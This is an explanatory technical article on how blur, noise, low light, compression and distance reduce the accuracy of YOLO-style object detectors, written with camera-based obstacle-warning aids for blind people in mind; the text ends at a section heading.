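# How image quality and distance affect object detection, and what this means for devices worn by blind people

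## How object detectors work and how their accuracy is scored

An object detector is a computer model that takes an image and returns a list of the objects it finds there. Each entry has a box (a rectangle around the object), a class (a name such as "person" or "bench") and a confidence score (the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely the detection is to be correct). Cars, warehouse robots and security cameras use object detectors, as do many experimental aids for blind and low-vision people, in which a small camera films the way ahead and a voice or vibration warns the wearer.

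Researchers usually test detectors on photographs that a sighted person took in decent light with the subject in view. When a camera is worn on the body, walking blurs the images, dusk darkens them, and an important object, such as a bicycle, may still be far away. A driver can see a cyclist that the car's detector missed, but a blind wearer can't, so any loss of accuracy matters more here than in most uses of object detection.

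### The devices and what they report

Hersh's (2022) review, *Wearable Travel Aids for Blind and Partially Sighted People*, found that the long cane and the guide dog remain the most common aids. A cane doesn't detect distant obstacles or anything at head height. In a survey of 300 blind people that Hersh cites, about 40% had a head-height collision at least once a year, and 15% had one every month. A camera could detect the obstacles a cane misses, and a wearable one leaves a hand free for the cane.

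Cameras mounted on glasses sit at eye level, which, as Hersh notes, spares blind users much of the trouble of aiming them. Chest and strap cameras point wherever the torso points. A phone on a lanyard adds no cost if the wearer already owns the phone, but it swings and twists with every step.

Philstar (2026) describes commercial glasses such as Ray-Ban Meta, which start at $299, and EchoVision, which the Californian start-up Agiga planned to launch in early 2026 for $599. EchoVision has a 110-degree camera, so the wearer needs to turn their head less. The Dutch company Envision sells the Ally Solos glasses, which, according to Double Tap's *Envision Launches Ally Solos*, pair with a phone that runs the assistant. Products like these mostly respond when the wearer asks them to read a letter aloud, describe a room or name a familiar face.

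Research prototypes are more often designed to warn the user without being asked. *Assisting blind people with AI and audio using smart glasses* (Hammady and Kumari, 2026) describes one built for a university campus on the Vuzix Blade 2, a commercially available pair of smart glasses. The prototype announces obstacles within one metre, roughly the distance a cane already covers, and reads text aloud.

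### Which models they run in 2026

The warning systems tend to use detectors from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, whose smaller versions fit on a phone or a headset. Hammady and Kumari chose YOLOv8-S. In *ROD-Dataset*, Zandi, Azami and colleagues (2026) trained six small versions, from YOLOv8n to YOLO26n, to detect street obstacles for pedestrians. The company Ultralytics publishes YOLO26, and Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe it in detail in *Ultralytics YOLO26*. The overview *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) already lists a successor, YOLO27.

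A standard detector can detect only the classes in its training data. An open-vocabulary detector searches for whatever is named in a text prompt. It converts the prompt and each region of the image into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. YOLOE-26 is the open-vocabulary version of YOLO26. *Assisting the blind to reach daily objects using smart glasses* describes glasses that use this kind of detector. The user says "red bottle", and stereo tones guide their hand towards it.

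Commercial glasses rely on vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. TechCity names Meta's Llama, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity as the models behind Envision's Ally assistant at its 2025 launch. Pratt Institute's *Assistive Technology* (2026) names GPT-5 for another Envision product, the Envision Glasses. These lists go out of date quickly because a company can change the model without changing the hardware. The frames used for Ally Solos first went on sale in December 2024 with GPT-4o. Meta AI provides the descriptions on Ray-Ban Meta, and UploadVR points out that Meta warns users in its terms not to rely on them.

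A VLM normally answers with a sentence, without a box or a confidence score. The measures below therefore can't be applied to it directly, and a tester has to judge whether each statement is correct.

### One frame, from the lens to the alert

When someone wearing Hammady and Kumari's glasses walks towards a bench, the camera first exposes a frame by letting light fall on the sensor for a fraction of a second. In poor light, it can expose the frame for longer, but movement then blurs the picture. It can also amplify the weak signal, but this amplifies the random errors too.

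If the detector runs on a phone or a server, an encoder must compress each frame before the glasses send it. The encoder cuts the image into blocks, rewrites each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the amount of each pattern. Hao, Pei and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding the Impact of Image Quality and Distance of Objects* that the quantization parameter (QP) controls this rounding. A higher QP makes a smaller file with more visible damage. Hammady and Kumari's paper describes detection on a server in one place and on the glasses in another, so it is hard to tell whether compression affected their system.

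The image is then resized to fit the detector. The YOLO models in these studies typically take an image of 640 by 640 pixels, while the Vuzix camera films at 1,920 by 1,080, so the frame and the bench in it shrink to a third of their original width.

Layers of learned filters then turn the pixels into grids of numbers that encode edges, textures and parts of objects. YOLO26 uses three grids, with cells that each cover 8 × 8, 16 × 16 or 32 × 32 pixels. A 640 × 640 image therefore has 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells, or 8,400 in total. The model uses the finest grid for small objects and the coarsest for large ones. For each cell, it computes four numbers that define a box, plus one score per class.

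At this stage, an object narrower than 8 pixels can fall between the cell centres, as Jocher and colleagues explain. Under the older training method, such an object could end up with no cell, and the model learned nothing from it. YOLO26's training treats any side shorter than 8 pixels as if it were 16 pixels long when it picks the cells. In their test, this raised the score for small objects slightly, from 29.0 to 29.6 out of 100.

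One bench triggers many neighbouring cells, so the raw output contains many nearly identical boxes. The usual fix is non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest confidence among overlapping boxes of the same class and deletes the others. YOLO26 can skip this step because its default output stage is trained to produce one box per object, with at most 300 per image. This lowers accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points.

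The software then discards every box whose confidence falls below a set threshold. Hammady and Kumari's system follows the surviving boxes from frame to frame and estimates how far away each object is:

distance = focal length × real width of the object ÷ width of its box in pixels

An inaccurate box produces a wrong distance. If the box around a bench is 20% too narrow, the bench seems 25% farther away than it is. A synthetic voice then speaks the warning. The estimated delay from camera to speech is 250 to 300 milliseconds. This estimate comes from logs of simulated walks, because the delay was not measured separately in the field.

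### The vocabulary of image quality

A degradation is any change that makes an image worse than a clean original. The same few kinds come up throughout the research:

- *Spatial resolution* is the number of pixels in the image. It says little about any one object, since a large image may still contain a tiny pedestrian. The height of the object in pixels, in the image the detector receives, is the *pixels on target*.
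- *Amplitude resolution* is how finely the pixel values survive compression. QP controls it.
- *Blur* spreads the light from one point over several pixels, because something moved or because the lens was out of focus.
- *Noise* is random variation in pixel values. It does most harm in dim light, where there is little signal to compete with it.
- *Exposure* is the amount of light the sensor collected. Too little turns shadows solid black and too much turns bright areas solid white.
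- *Framing* is the choice of what the picture includes. A perfectly sharp photograph that cuts off half the bus has bad framing, and a photographer who can't see the screen has no easy way to check.

### Scoring a detector

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn or checked. The standard measure of whether two boxes match is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the area they cover together. If a true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 25 pixels too far to the right, they overlap on 15,000 square pixels and together cover 25,000, so the IoU is 0.6. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) says that most applications accept an IoU of 0.5 or more, so this box would count as a match. The paper, a study of aircraft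 landing, uses a threshold of 0.7, which the box would fail.

Suppose ten people are in view and the detector reports eight boxes. Six boxes are correct and two are false alarms, which leaves four people with no correct box. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, here 6/8 = 0.75. Recall is the share of people present that the detector found, here 6/10 = 0.60.

Neither number belongs to the model alone, because both depend on the confidence threshold. An invented but typical run for the same scene might look like this:

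| Confidence threshold | Boxes reported | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 8 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

With a lower threshold, the detector finds more people but also raises more false alarms. It doesn't draw a correct box around the tenth person, perhaps mostly hidden behind a van, at any threshold in the table.

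Average precision (AP) summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall in one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes the usual method, which assigns each level of recall the best precision found at any higher recall. For the four rows above, this gives 1.00 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.57 × 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.10, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the APs over all classes.

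Two versions of mAP are in circulation, and they are easy to confuse. One counts a box as correct from an IoU of 0.5. The other averages the results for ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and so punishes loose boxes. On COCO, the standard benchmark of everyday photographs, the largest YOLO26 model scores 75.0 on the lenient version and 57.5 on the strict one. (Papers write these scores either as percentages or as fractions of 1.)

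### What one average hides

An AP of 0.69 summarises a detector's results across every confidence threshold, but *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) points out that whoever deploys a detector has to choose one, so the AP doesn't describe how a wearable device would perform. Hammady and Kumari report an overall mAP of 0.877. In a validation run on 1,340 images, their detector produced 2,903 boxes for 3,332 labelled objects, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.76. It therefore missed 784 objects, nearly one in four, which can't be worked out from the mAP alone.

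Zandi and colleagues argue that a warning device should prioritize recall, because a false alarm causes only an unnecessary vibration, while a miss means the user walks into an obstacle. This seems right, though it slightly understates the harm of false alarms, since people will stop using a device that buzzes constantly. The common practice of choosing the threshold with the best F1 score therefore seems odd for these devices, because F1 weights precision and recall equally and a pedestrian has no obvious reason to.

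Of the six models Zandi and colleagues ranked, YOLOv9t had the highest mAP and YOLO12n the highest recall. Those two differed in recall by less than one percentage point, and each was trained only once, so their order is weak evidence that one is better. The differences between classes are much larger. YOLO26n has an average recall of 0.876, but only 0.787 for people, 0.730 for motorcycles and 0.644 for dustbins. It missed about 68 of the 320 people in the test images. The average is higher partly because it gives every class the same weight, so 19 traffic barrels, all of them found, count as much as the 320 people. Similarly, in Hammady and Kumari's results, an AP of 0.995 for tents, which few pedestrians need to worry about, helps to offset 0.802 for stairs and 0.694 for metal bollards.

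The average score also obscures how accuracy varies with object size. COCO classes an object as small if it covers less than 32 × 32 pixels and large if it covers more than 96 × 96, according to *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*. About 41% of COCO's objects are small and 24% are large, according to the benchmark's notes as reproduced in ztlevi's GitBook. The largest YOLO26 model scores 73.3 on large objects and 41.8 on small ones. That gap of more than 31 points is much larger than the 1.6 to 2.8 points by which YOLO26 beats YOLO11, an earlier generation, at equal model size.

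An object can look small in an image because it is far away, like a distant pedestrian, or because it is small, like a fork on a table. A benchmark without recorded distances can't show how recall falls as people get farther away. Hao and colleagues object that studies usually average results over all objects regardless of distance. For navigation, they prefer the detection range, which is the greatest distance at which recall and precision both stay above stated thresholds. It is measured in metres, so a designer can weigh it against how fast people walk.

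## What optics predicts about distance, blur and darkness

The number of pixels an object covers depends on its size, its distance and the lens, so a designer can estimate the detection range before testing. The designer can estimate motion blur from the same geometry. Both estimates are rough, but they show why blur and darkness do more harm when an object is farther away.

### Pixels on target

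Light from a person's head and light from their feet pass through the lens and land at two different points on the sensor. The rays form two similar triangles, one outside the camera and one inside. The person's height divided by their distance therefore equals the height of their image divided by the focal length, which is roughly the distance from the lens to the sensor. This gives:

pixels on target = f × h / R

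Here h is the object's height, R is its distance and f is the focal length in pixels. The focal length equals half the image width in pixels divided by the tangent of half the viewing angle. For a camera that records 2,208 pixels across a 90-degree view, f = 1,104 ÷ tan 45° = 1,104 pixels.

A person 1.7 m tall and 10 m away is then 1,104 × 1.7 ÷ 10 = 188 pixels tall. Many detectors first shrink the frame to a width of 640 pixels, which reduces f to 320 and the person's height to 54 pixels. The widths below are for a person 0.5 m wide.

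| Distance | Height, full frame | Height, shrunk frame | Width, full frame | Width, shrunk frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 375 | 109 | 110 | 32 |
| 10 m | 188 | 54 | 55 | 16 |
| 20 m | 94 | 27 | 28 | 8 |
| 40 m | 47 | 14 | 14 | 4 |

A camera with twice as many pixels across would double the full-frame figures but not change the shrunk ones. It therefore adds range only if the software also gives the detector a larger image.

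A wider view also reduces range. If the lens of EchoVision's 110-degree camera keeps straight lines straight, f is only 224 in a 640-pixel image, and the person at 10 m is 38 pixels tall instead of 54. The formula does not hold for fisheye lenses, which bend straight lines to fit in an even wider view. *Parameterized Synthetic Image Data Set for Fisheye Lens* (2018) describes photographs of pens, computers and a bottle taken through a 185-degree lens, in which objects near the edge covered fewer pixels because the lens compresses that part of the scene. A cyclist coming from a side street would first appear to a pedestrian's fisheye camera in this compressed area.

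Distance affects a detector mainly through this change in size. *Mask R-CNN Based Object Detection for Intelligent Wireless Power Transfer* (2020) tested this with smartphones photographed from 1.2 to 3.5 m, with each photo saved in two sizes. At a given distance, AP was generally higher on the larger version. The smaller version did slightly better at 2 m, but this may be chance, as there were only 100 photos per distance. At 3.5 m, the phone covered about 28 × 14 pixels even in the larger version, and AP fell to 31.5%.

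Detection accuracy falls gradually with distance, so any figure for a detector's range depends on how many misses the designer will accept. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) used simulated street scenes and trained a separate network for each of several pixel sizes. Average precision (AP) fell smoothly with distance for every pixel size, reaching 0.5 at 55 m with one and at 110 m with another.

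### From pixels to metres

If a detector needs at least p pixels, the formula can be turned round to give the greatest distance at which an object is still big enough:

maximum range = f × h / p

Chauhan, Jain and colleagues (2026) use this in *HEROIC* to plan searches by a drone and a walking robot. They measured a threshold of about 30 pixels for their detector. Their camera has a wide view (a focal length of 244 pixels in a 640 × 480 image), so a standing person is big enough up to 13.8 m away and a 15 m church up to 122 m. With the same threshold, a standing person would be big enough for the 2,208-pixel camera up to 63 m away at full resolution and 18 m after the image is shrunk.

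The predicted range is much shorter for low obstacles. A kerb 12 cm high is about 8 pixels tall at 5 m in the shrunk image, and it reaches 30 pixels only at 1.3 m, where the cane is about to touch it anyway. A detector might recognize a kerb from its length instead of its height, so this estimate is pessimistic, but it suggests that a range quoted for detecting people is a poor guide to the range for steps and kerbs.

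Chauhan and colleagues also use the maximum range to interpret the absence of a detection. Their walking robot marks a patch of ground as searched only if it was close enough to resolve the target there. The same rule would suit a wearable device, because without it the user can't tell whether silence means that the path is clear or that an obstacle is still too far away to detect.

In the 1950s, long before engineers needed pixel thresholds for detectors, the US Army researcher John Johnson worked out how many pairs of light and dark lines a human viewer must be able to resolve across a target's narrow side. A viewer has even odds of noticing the target with about one pair, recognizing its type with four and identifying it with a little over six. Each pair needs at least two pixels, so identification at even odds takes about 13 pixels. *Air Observe System*, a paper on small observation aircraft,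 gives a figure of 66 pixels, give or take 12, for near-certain identification. A pixel threshold therefore means very little without a stated probability of success.

According to the camera maker Infiniti Optics, the Johnson criteria apply to thermal cameras, while ordinary surveillance cameras use DORI, short for detection, observation, recognition and identification. Axis' *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2014* (2026) lists the four levels in pixels per metre at the object. Dividing f by each level gives the distance at which the example camera reaches it:

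| Level | What a viewer can tell | Pixels per metre | Range, full frame | Range, shrunk frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether anyone is there | 25 | 44 m | 13 m |
| Observation | How many people, distinctive clothing | 63 | 18 m | 5 m |
| Recognition | Whether it is someone seen before | 125 | 9 m | 2.6 m |
| Identification | Who it is | 250 | 4.4 m | 1.3 m |

These numbers are partly conventions inherited from old equipment. Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* traces the 250 to the assumption that a viewer can identify a person who fills the height of a PAL monitor, the old European television format. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025) replaced the four levels with seven, which Axis' *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025) lists. The lowest is 20 pixels per metre, enough to tell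 whether something is moving, and the highest is 1,500. Telling people from vehicles or animals now requires 80 pixels per metre, which makes a 1.7 m person 136 pixels tall.

For a standing person, Chauhan and colleagues' 30 pixels equal only 18 pixels per metre, which is below the lowest new level. This does not show that software sees better than security guards, because the tasks and the acceptable error rates differ. Axis warns in both documents that the levels apply to people watching video and that software needs other definitions. A claim that a wearable camera "meets DORI" at some distance would therefore not be evidence of how well its detector works.

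### How the network limits small and large objects

Some of the detector's filter layers halve the width and height of their input. After three halvings, each cell in the finest grid covers 8 × 8 pixels of the shrunk frame. The person at 10 m is about seven cells tall and two wide. At 40 m, they are less than two cells tall and about half a cell wide, so one set of numbers has to encode the whole person together with whatever is beside them.

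The finest grid keeps the most detail, but it comes from fewer layers and each of its cells draws on a smaller part of the scene, so it represents edges and textures better than whole objects. Because the coarse grids represent whole objects but have lost the detail, most detectors pass information from them back to the fine grids, in a design called a feature pyramid. This adds some context for small objects, but it can't restore detail that resizing removed.

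A larger input image would help but would require much more computation. *Scale Normalized Image Pyramids with AutoFocus for Object Detection* (2021) proposes avoiding most of that extra computation by searching a coarse image for regions likely to contain small objects and enlarging only those. It reports that the search missed fewer objects when the coarse image had a higher resolution. At the higher of two resolutions, regions making up 5% of the image area were enough to include every object the detector could confidently detect. This saves a lot of computation, but the method can't enlarge an object that leaves no trace in the coarse image.

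Detectors can also miss very near objects because they appear too large. In the shrunk frame, a person 1 m away would be 544 pixels tall, but a widescreen frame 640 pixels wide is only 360 pixels tall, so the image shows a torso without head or feet. If the training photographs contained few such close-ups, the detector may not recognise the torso as a person. Higher resolution adds to the problem because the same object is four times as many pixels wide in a 2,560-pixel image as in a 640-pixel one, and may be too large for the detector's coarsest grid.

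Hao and colleagues therefore argue that three grids may be enough for 640-pixel images but that 2,560-pixel images need five. They trained versions of YOLOv5 with three, four and five grids and tested them on pedestrians and riders in street photographs:

| Test images | mAP, 3 grids | mAP, 4 grids | mAP, 5 grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low resolution | 45.7 | 47.9 | 48.5 |
| Medium resolution | 72.7 | 74.4 | 75.2 |
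| High resolution | 74.9 | 76.7 | 77.5 |

Five grids beat three by 2.6 points on the high-resolution images, as expected. But they also won by 2.8 points on the low-resolution images, where the argument predicts little benefit. The five-grid network has more layers, and perhaps that accounts for much of the gain. (The rows come from different collections of photographs, so the differences between them aren't purely effects of resolution.)

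### Blur from a turning head

When a camera rotates, the whole scene slides across the sensor. Near the centre of the image, a small rotation shifts every point by f times the angle in radians. The angle is the speed of rotation multiplied by the exposure time, so:

blur in pixels = f × angular speed × exposure time

At 50 degrees a second, or 0.87 radians a second, and an exposure of 1/60 s, the example camera smears each point over 1,104 × 0.87 ÷ 60 = 16 pixels. A person 0.5 m wide is 55 pixels wide at 10 m but only 14 at 40 m, so at the longer distance the smear is wider than the person. Dividing the blur by the object's width in pixels gives:

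relative blur = angular speed × exposure time × R / w

where w is the object's real width. The focal length has cancelled out. Neither more pixels nor a longer lens reduces this kind of blur relative to the object, and shrinking the frame doesn't change it either. What counts is how far the camera turned while it was collecting light, and how far away the object is.

Sideways movement blurs an object by the same fraction of its width at any distance. A cyclist crossing the view at 5 m/s, for example, travels 8 cm during a 1/60 s exposure. Only rotation of the camera blurs distant objects more relative to their size, which matters for head-worn cameras because people turn their heads a lot.

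The head rotates least when someone walks in a straight line. *The human vestibulo-ocular reflex during linear locomotion* (2001) reports peak speeds of about 17 degrees a second, for both nodding and turning, at a fairly brisk 100 metres a minute. *Head perturbations during walking while viewing a head-fixed target* (1995) reports average peaks between 6 and 36 degrees a second. Nodding was faster on the ground than on a treadmill, so treadmill tests may overstate how well a head-worn camera performs.

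Few of these measurements come from blind people. Miura, Okochi and colleagues (2024), in *Examining How Interaural Differences Owing to Head Rotation during Walking*, filmed two blind and two sighted men walking straight ahead. Their heads swung from side to side by 6.6 degrees on average and 11.1 at most. The blind and sighted men did not differ significantly, but a study of four men was unlikely to detect a difference. If the swing is smooth and repeats about 0.9 times a second, a typical rate for walking, the head reaches 19 degrees a second during an average swing and 31 during the largest. Both speeds fit the older measurements.

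Turning to look at or listen to something is much faster. In *Continuous Monitoring of Head Turns*, Cho, Dibble and Fino (2025) taped motion sensors to 24 healthy young adults for about a week of ordinary life. The participants made some 5,200 head turns a day. The average peak speed was 104 degrees a second and the median was 84, because a minority of very fast turns raised the average. At the upper back, a rough stand-in for a chest-mounted camera, the average peak was 74. For turns in which the head moved faster than the body, it was 140. *Envelope statistics of self-motion signals experienced by human subjects during everyday activities* (Carriot, Jamali and colleagues, 2017) reports rare extremes of around 450 degrees a second.

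| Movement | Peak speed | Blur at 1/60 s, full frame | Distance at which blur is as wide as a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head, straight walking | 17°/s | 5 pixels | 101 m |
| Head, straight walking, high figure | 36°/s | 12 pixels | 48 m |
| Upper back, average turn | 74°/s | 24 pixels | 23 m |
| Head, average turn | 104°/s | 33 pixels | 17 m |
| Head, turning faster than the body | 140°/s | 45 pixels | 12 m |

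Steady walking rotates a worn camera at less than 50 degrees a second, but most turns exceed that speed at their fastest. The camera should therefore produce mostly usable frames, with bursts of bad ones when the wearer turns towards something new. A chest-mounted camera should produce fewer bad frames than one on glasses, unless it hangs loosely and swings.

People with low vision may turn their heads more slowly. In *Head and Eye Control in Persons with Low Vision during Urban Navigation*, Beheshti, Rizzo and colleagues (2025) recorded 21 of them walking to a subway while wearing camera glasses. Those with less sharp vision or a loss of side vision turned their heads at lower peak speeds than sighted walkers. It is unclear whether this holds for people with no sight, since they have no view to keep steady.

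A sighted person hardly notices any of this because a reflex turns the eyes the opposite way as the head moves. *Reading from a Head-Fixed Display during Walking* (Borg, Casanova and Bootsma, 2015) explains that this reflex keeps the speed of a distant object's image across the retina below about 6 degrees a second, the speed at which sharpness starts to drop quickly. A camera fixed to a pair of glasses has no such correction unless its maker adds stabilization.

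### Focus, noise and dim light

Defocus mostly affects near objects. A lens brings one distance into perfect focus and spreads points at other distances into small discs. The diameter of a disc in pixels is about f × A × |1/R − 1/R₀|, where A is the width of the lens opening and R₀ is the distance in focus. With a 2 mm opening focused at 2 m, points on a distant cyclist become discs 1.1 pixels wide in the full frame, while points on a letter held at 20 cm become discs 10 pixels wide, enough to make small print unreadable. Defocus is therefore a minor problem for spotting obstacles down the street, unless the focus is stuck on something close.

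Darkness is harder to fix because photons arrive at random moments, so the number a pixel collects varies by about √N around an average of N. With 10,000 photons the variation is 1% of the signal, and with 100 it is 10%. This photon noise exists even with a perfect sensor, and real sensors add more noise. Raising the gain (the amplification of the signal) multiplies the photon noise by the same factor as the signal, so only more light reduces that noise relative to the signal.

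To see what a longer exposure costs at dusk, suppose that a pixel receives 100 photons in 1/240 s, and that the head is turning at 50 degrees a second:

| Exposure | Photons | Noise relative to signal | Blur, full frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/240 s | 100 | 10% | 4 pixels |
| 1/60 s | 400 | 5% | 16 pixels |
| 1/15 s | 1,600 | 2.5% | 64 pixels |

Halving the noise by lengthening the exposure quadruples the motion blur. Automatic exposure on many consumer cameras favours a bright, low-noise picture, which suits someone who holds still for a photograph but seems a poor choice for someone walking.

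Some evidence suggests that detectors can tolerate a fair amount of gain. *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (2025) found no statistically significant difference in detection precision between no gain and a gain of 30 decibels (about 32-fold), but 40 decibels (100-fold) clearly reduced precision. The comparisons rest on few measurements, so 30 decibels may also reduce precision, but by too little for the test to detect. Even so, the result favours raising the gain before lengthening the exposure.

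A wider lens opening collects more light without adding motion blur. An f/1.8 lens gathers about 3.6 times as much light as an f/3.4 lens of the same focal length, yet the same study found no significant difference in detection precision across that range. The study cites this as a reason to buy cheaper lenses. That may be sound for cars with headlights, but a camera worn by a pedestrian at dusk needs the extra light more.

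Diffraction and noise limit what small pixels can record. Diffraction is the spreading of light as it passes through an opening, and it makes even a perfect f/2 lens turn a point of green light into a spot nearly 3 micrometres across. Pixels in phone-sized cameras are often around 1 micrometre wide, so neighbouring pixels partly record the same spot. Small pixels also hold less charge and are noisier. Shrinking the frame to 640 pixels reduces random noise to less than a third of its original level if the software averages about 12 original pixels into each new one.

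The same limits apply to magnification. *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) simulated satellite cameras with a fixed 5 cm opening and found that a network classified places best at focal lengths of about 0.4 to 0.6 m. A longer focal length puts more pixels on the target but spreads the same light more thinly over them. This trade-off applies to any zoom lens whose opening doesn't grow with its focal length, although satellite images are very different from street scenes.

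Noise also affects distant objects more. A person at 40 m covers a sixteenth as many pixels as at 10 m, so random errors cancel out less and the error in the person's average brightness is four times as large. Blur is also four times as large relative to the person's size. A detector that finds a person at 10 m at dusk may therefore miss one at 40 m in the same frame.

### What the formulas leave out

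The number of pixels an object covers doesn't measure its contrast with the background. If a dark coat is only 5% dimmer than the hedge behind it, 10% noise can hide its outline, while a reflective vest of the same size would stand out. Glare from a low sun can also reduce contrast without making anything smaller or blurrier.

Occlusion is easier to include, at least roughly. Chauhan and colleagues replace the object's full height with its visible height. For their camera, the maximum range for a person falls from 13.8 m to 7.6 m if rubble leaves 55% of the person visible, and to 4.2 m if it leaves 30%. This correction treats every part of the body as equally informative, which is doubtful. A head and shoulders visible above a parked car are probably easier to recognize than the same height of legs visible below it.

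Clutter causes false detections, which the formulas don't account for because they deal only with objects that are really there. Chauhan and colleagues' detector still reported tens of false targets per mission. A pile of rubble or a coat on a railing can look like a person even when it covers many pixels.

Training matters as much as any of these. Two detectors that receive the same 30 pixels will perform differently if one was trained on street scenes with many distant pedestrians and the other on holiday photographs with people in the foreground. Even for a single model, the best image scale can depend on the class. In the satellite simulations, swimming pools were easiest to classify at a focal length of 0.3 m, which was shorter than the best focal length for most other places.

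## Tests on standard photographs that were degraded on purpose

To measure how much blur or noise lowers a detector's accuracy, researchers need a clean and a degraded version of the same scene. Cameras rarely produce such pairs, so most researchers take photographs that people have already labelled and degrade them with software. They then run the detector on both versions and compare the scores. The objects and their true boxes are the same in both, so any change in the score comes from the degradation.

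Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted this design from an earlier benchmark for image classification to test object detection. They used 15 degradations, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression, each at five severity levels. That makes 75 degraded copies of each of COCO's 5,000 validation photographs, or 375,000 in all. They called this set COCO-C and made similar sets from two other collections. Developers are not supposed to train on the 15 degradations, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a detector works on images with flaws that were not in its training data.

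The benchmark averages a detector's score over all 75 conditions and divides the average by the clean score. The result is the detector's relative robustness:

relative robustness = mean score on degraded images ÷ score on clean images

Faster R-CNN, a standard detector of the time, gave these results:

| Photographs | Clean score | Mean degraded score | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC (simple everyday scenes) | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
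| COCO (everyday scenes) | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |

The Pascal scores use the lenient version of average precision (AP), which may make that row look slightly better. This doesn't affect the gap between COCO and Cityscapes, and Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects. A pedestrian's camera also films streets, so the Cityscapes row is probably the most relevant to a wearable device.

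Small detectors still lose about half their accuracy. In *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), YOLOv5s drops from 39.8 on COCO to 19.9 on COCO-C, and YOLOv8s drops from 46.1 to 25.5, keeping 55% of its original score. Hammady and Kumari chose a model of YOLOv8s size for their campus glasses, although they trained it on different classes.

A detector that scores higher on clean photographs can still lose just as many points on degraded ones. When Michaelis and colleagues gave Faster R-CNN a stronger backbone (the filter layers that turn pixels into features), its score rose by 5.0 points on clean photographs and 5.2 on degraded ones, so the loss stayed at about 18 points. The loss also stayed about the same for most individual types of degradation, but not for blur.

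Other groups have extended the design to infrared images and three-dimensional detection. They have also reused the name "COCO-C" for different tests. One gives each photograph a single degradation at a single level, and another simulates damaged cameras. A COCO-C score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which version it used.

### Which degradations cost the most

Detection scores differ greatly across the 15 degradations, which an average doesn't show. *VLOD-TTA* (2025) lists the scores separately for YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector with an AP of 51.9 on undegraded photographs by the lenient measure. Eight of the 15 scores are below.

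| Degradation | AP | Share of clean AP |
|---|---|---|
| Extra brightness | 47.3 | 91% |
| Fog | 45.9 | 88% |
| Reduced contrast | 27.5 | 53% |
| Defocus blur | 22.6 | 44% |
| JPEG compression | 14.0 | 27% |
| Motion blur | 13.4 | 26% |
| Gaussian noise | 7.8 | 15% |
| Pixelation | 6.2 | 12% |

The order would change with other severity settings, but the top and bottom rows differ sharply. Extra brightness alters almost every pixel but reduces detection accuracy very little. Michaelis and colleagues explain that changes like this leave local structure intact, while impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels) alters few pixels but disrupts the small patterns that a detector relies on. In their tests, degradations that changed the pixel values more tended to do slightly less harm. So a detector may work well on a picture that looks badly washed out to a sighted tester and poorly on one with only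 a little noise.

Niżeniec, Iwanowski and Gahbler (2026), in *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics*, found much the same pattern in five generations of YOLO, from YOLOv5 to YOLO11. On COCO, strong blur and noise harmed detection most, while mild blur, brightening and darkening harmed it least. Robustness hardly differed between generations. It depended more on model size, and the smallest variants were the least robust.

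They also found that the method of shrinking an image can matter more than the choice of detector. They turned random pixels black or white in photographs of workshop tools, then shrank the photographs in two ways. Bilinear interpolation, the usual default for YOLO, calculates each new pixel from the few old pixels nearest to it. When the image shrinks a lot, this method skips most of the original pixels, and a single bad pixel can pass straight into the result. Area interpolation averages all the old pixels that the new one covers.

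| Detector | mAP, bilinear | mAP, area |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 27.7 | 79.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 29.4 | 78.3 |
| YOLOv9 | 28.5 | 78.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 28.0 | 75.6 |
| YOLO11 | 21.8 | 74.6 |

The clean scores were 80 to 82, so area interpolation removed almost all of the damage. Training on milder noise must have helped these detectors, and tools on a plain background are easy to detect. Even so, one line of preprocessing made a difference of about 50 points, so it is worth checking which method a wearable device uses.

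It also suggests that tests on COCO exaggerate the effect of noise. COCO photographs are already about as small as the detector's input, so resizing them doesn't average away the noise that researchers add. A frame from smart glasses shrinks much more, so area interpolation would average away much of its noise.

A fall in the score is the net result of detections lost and gained. *Differences in Detection* (2026) compared one model's individual detections on images with and without medium Gaussian noise. The model lost a lot of accuracy despite having a backbone designed for robustness, but it also found some objects only in the noisy images. Noise therefore changes which objects a detector finds as well as how many. On a live camera, where the noise differs in every frame, this could make a detection flicker on and off.

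### The same name and number can mean different damage

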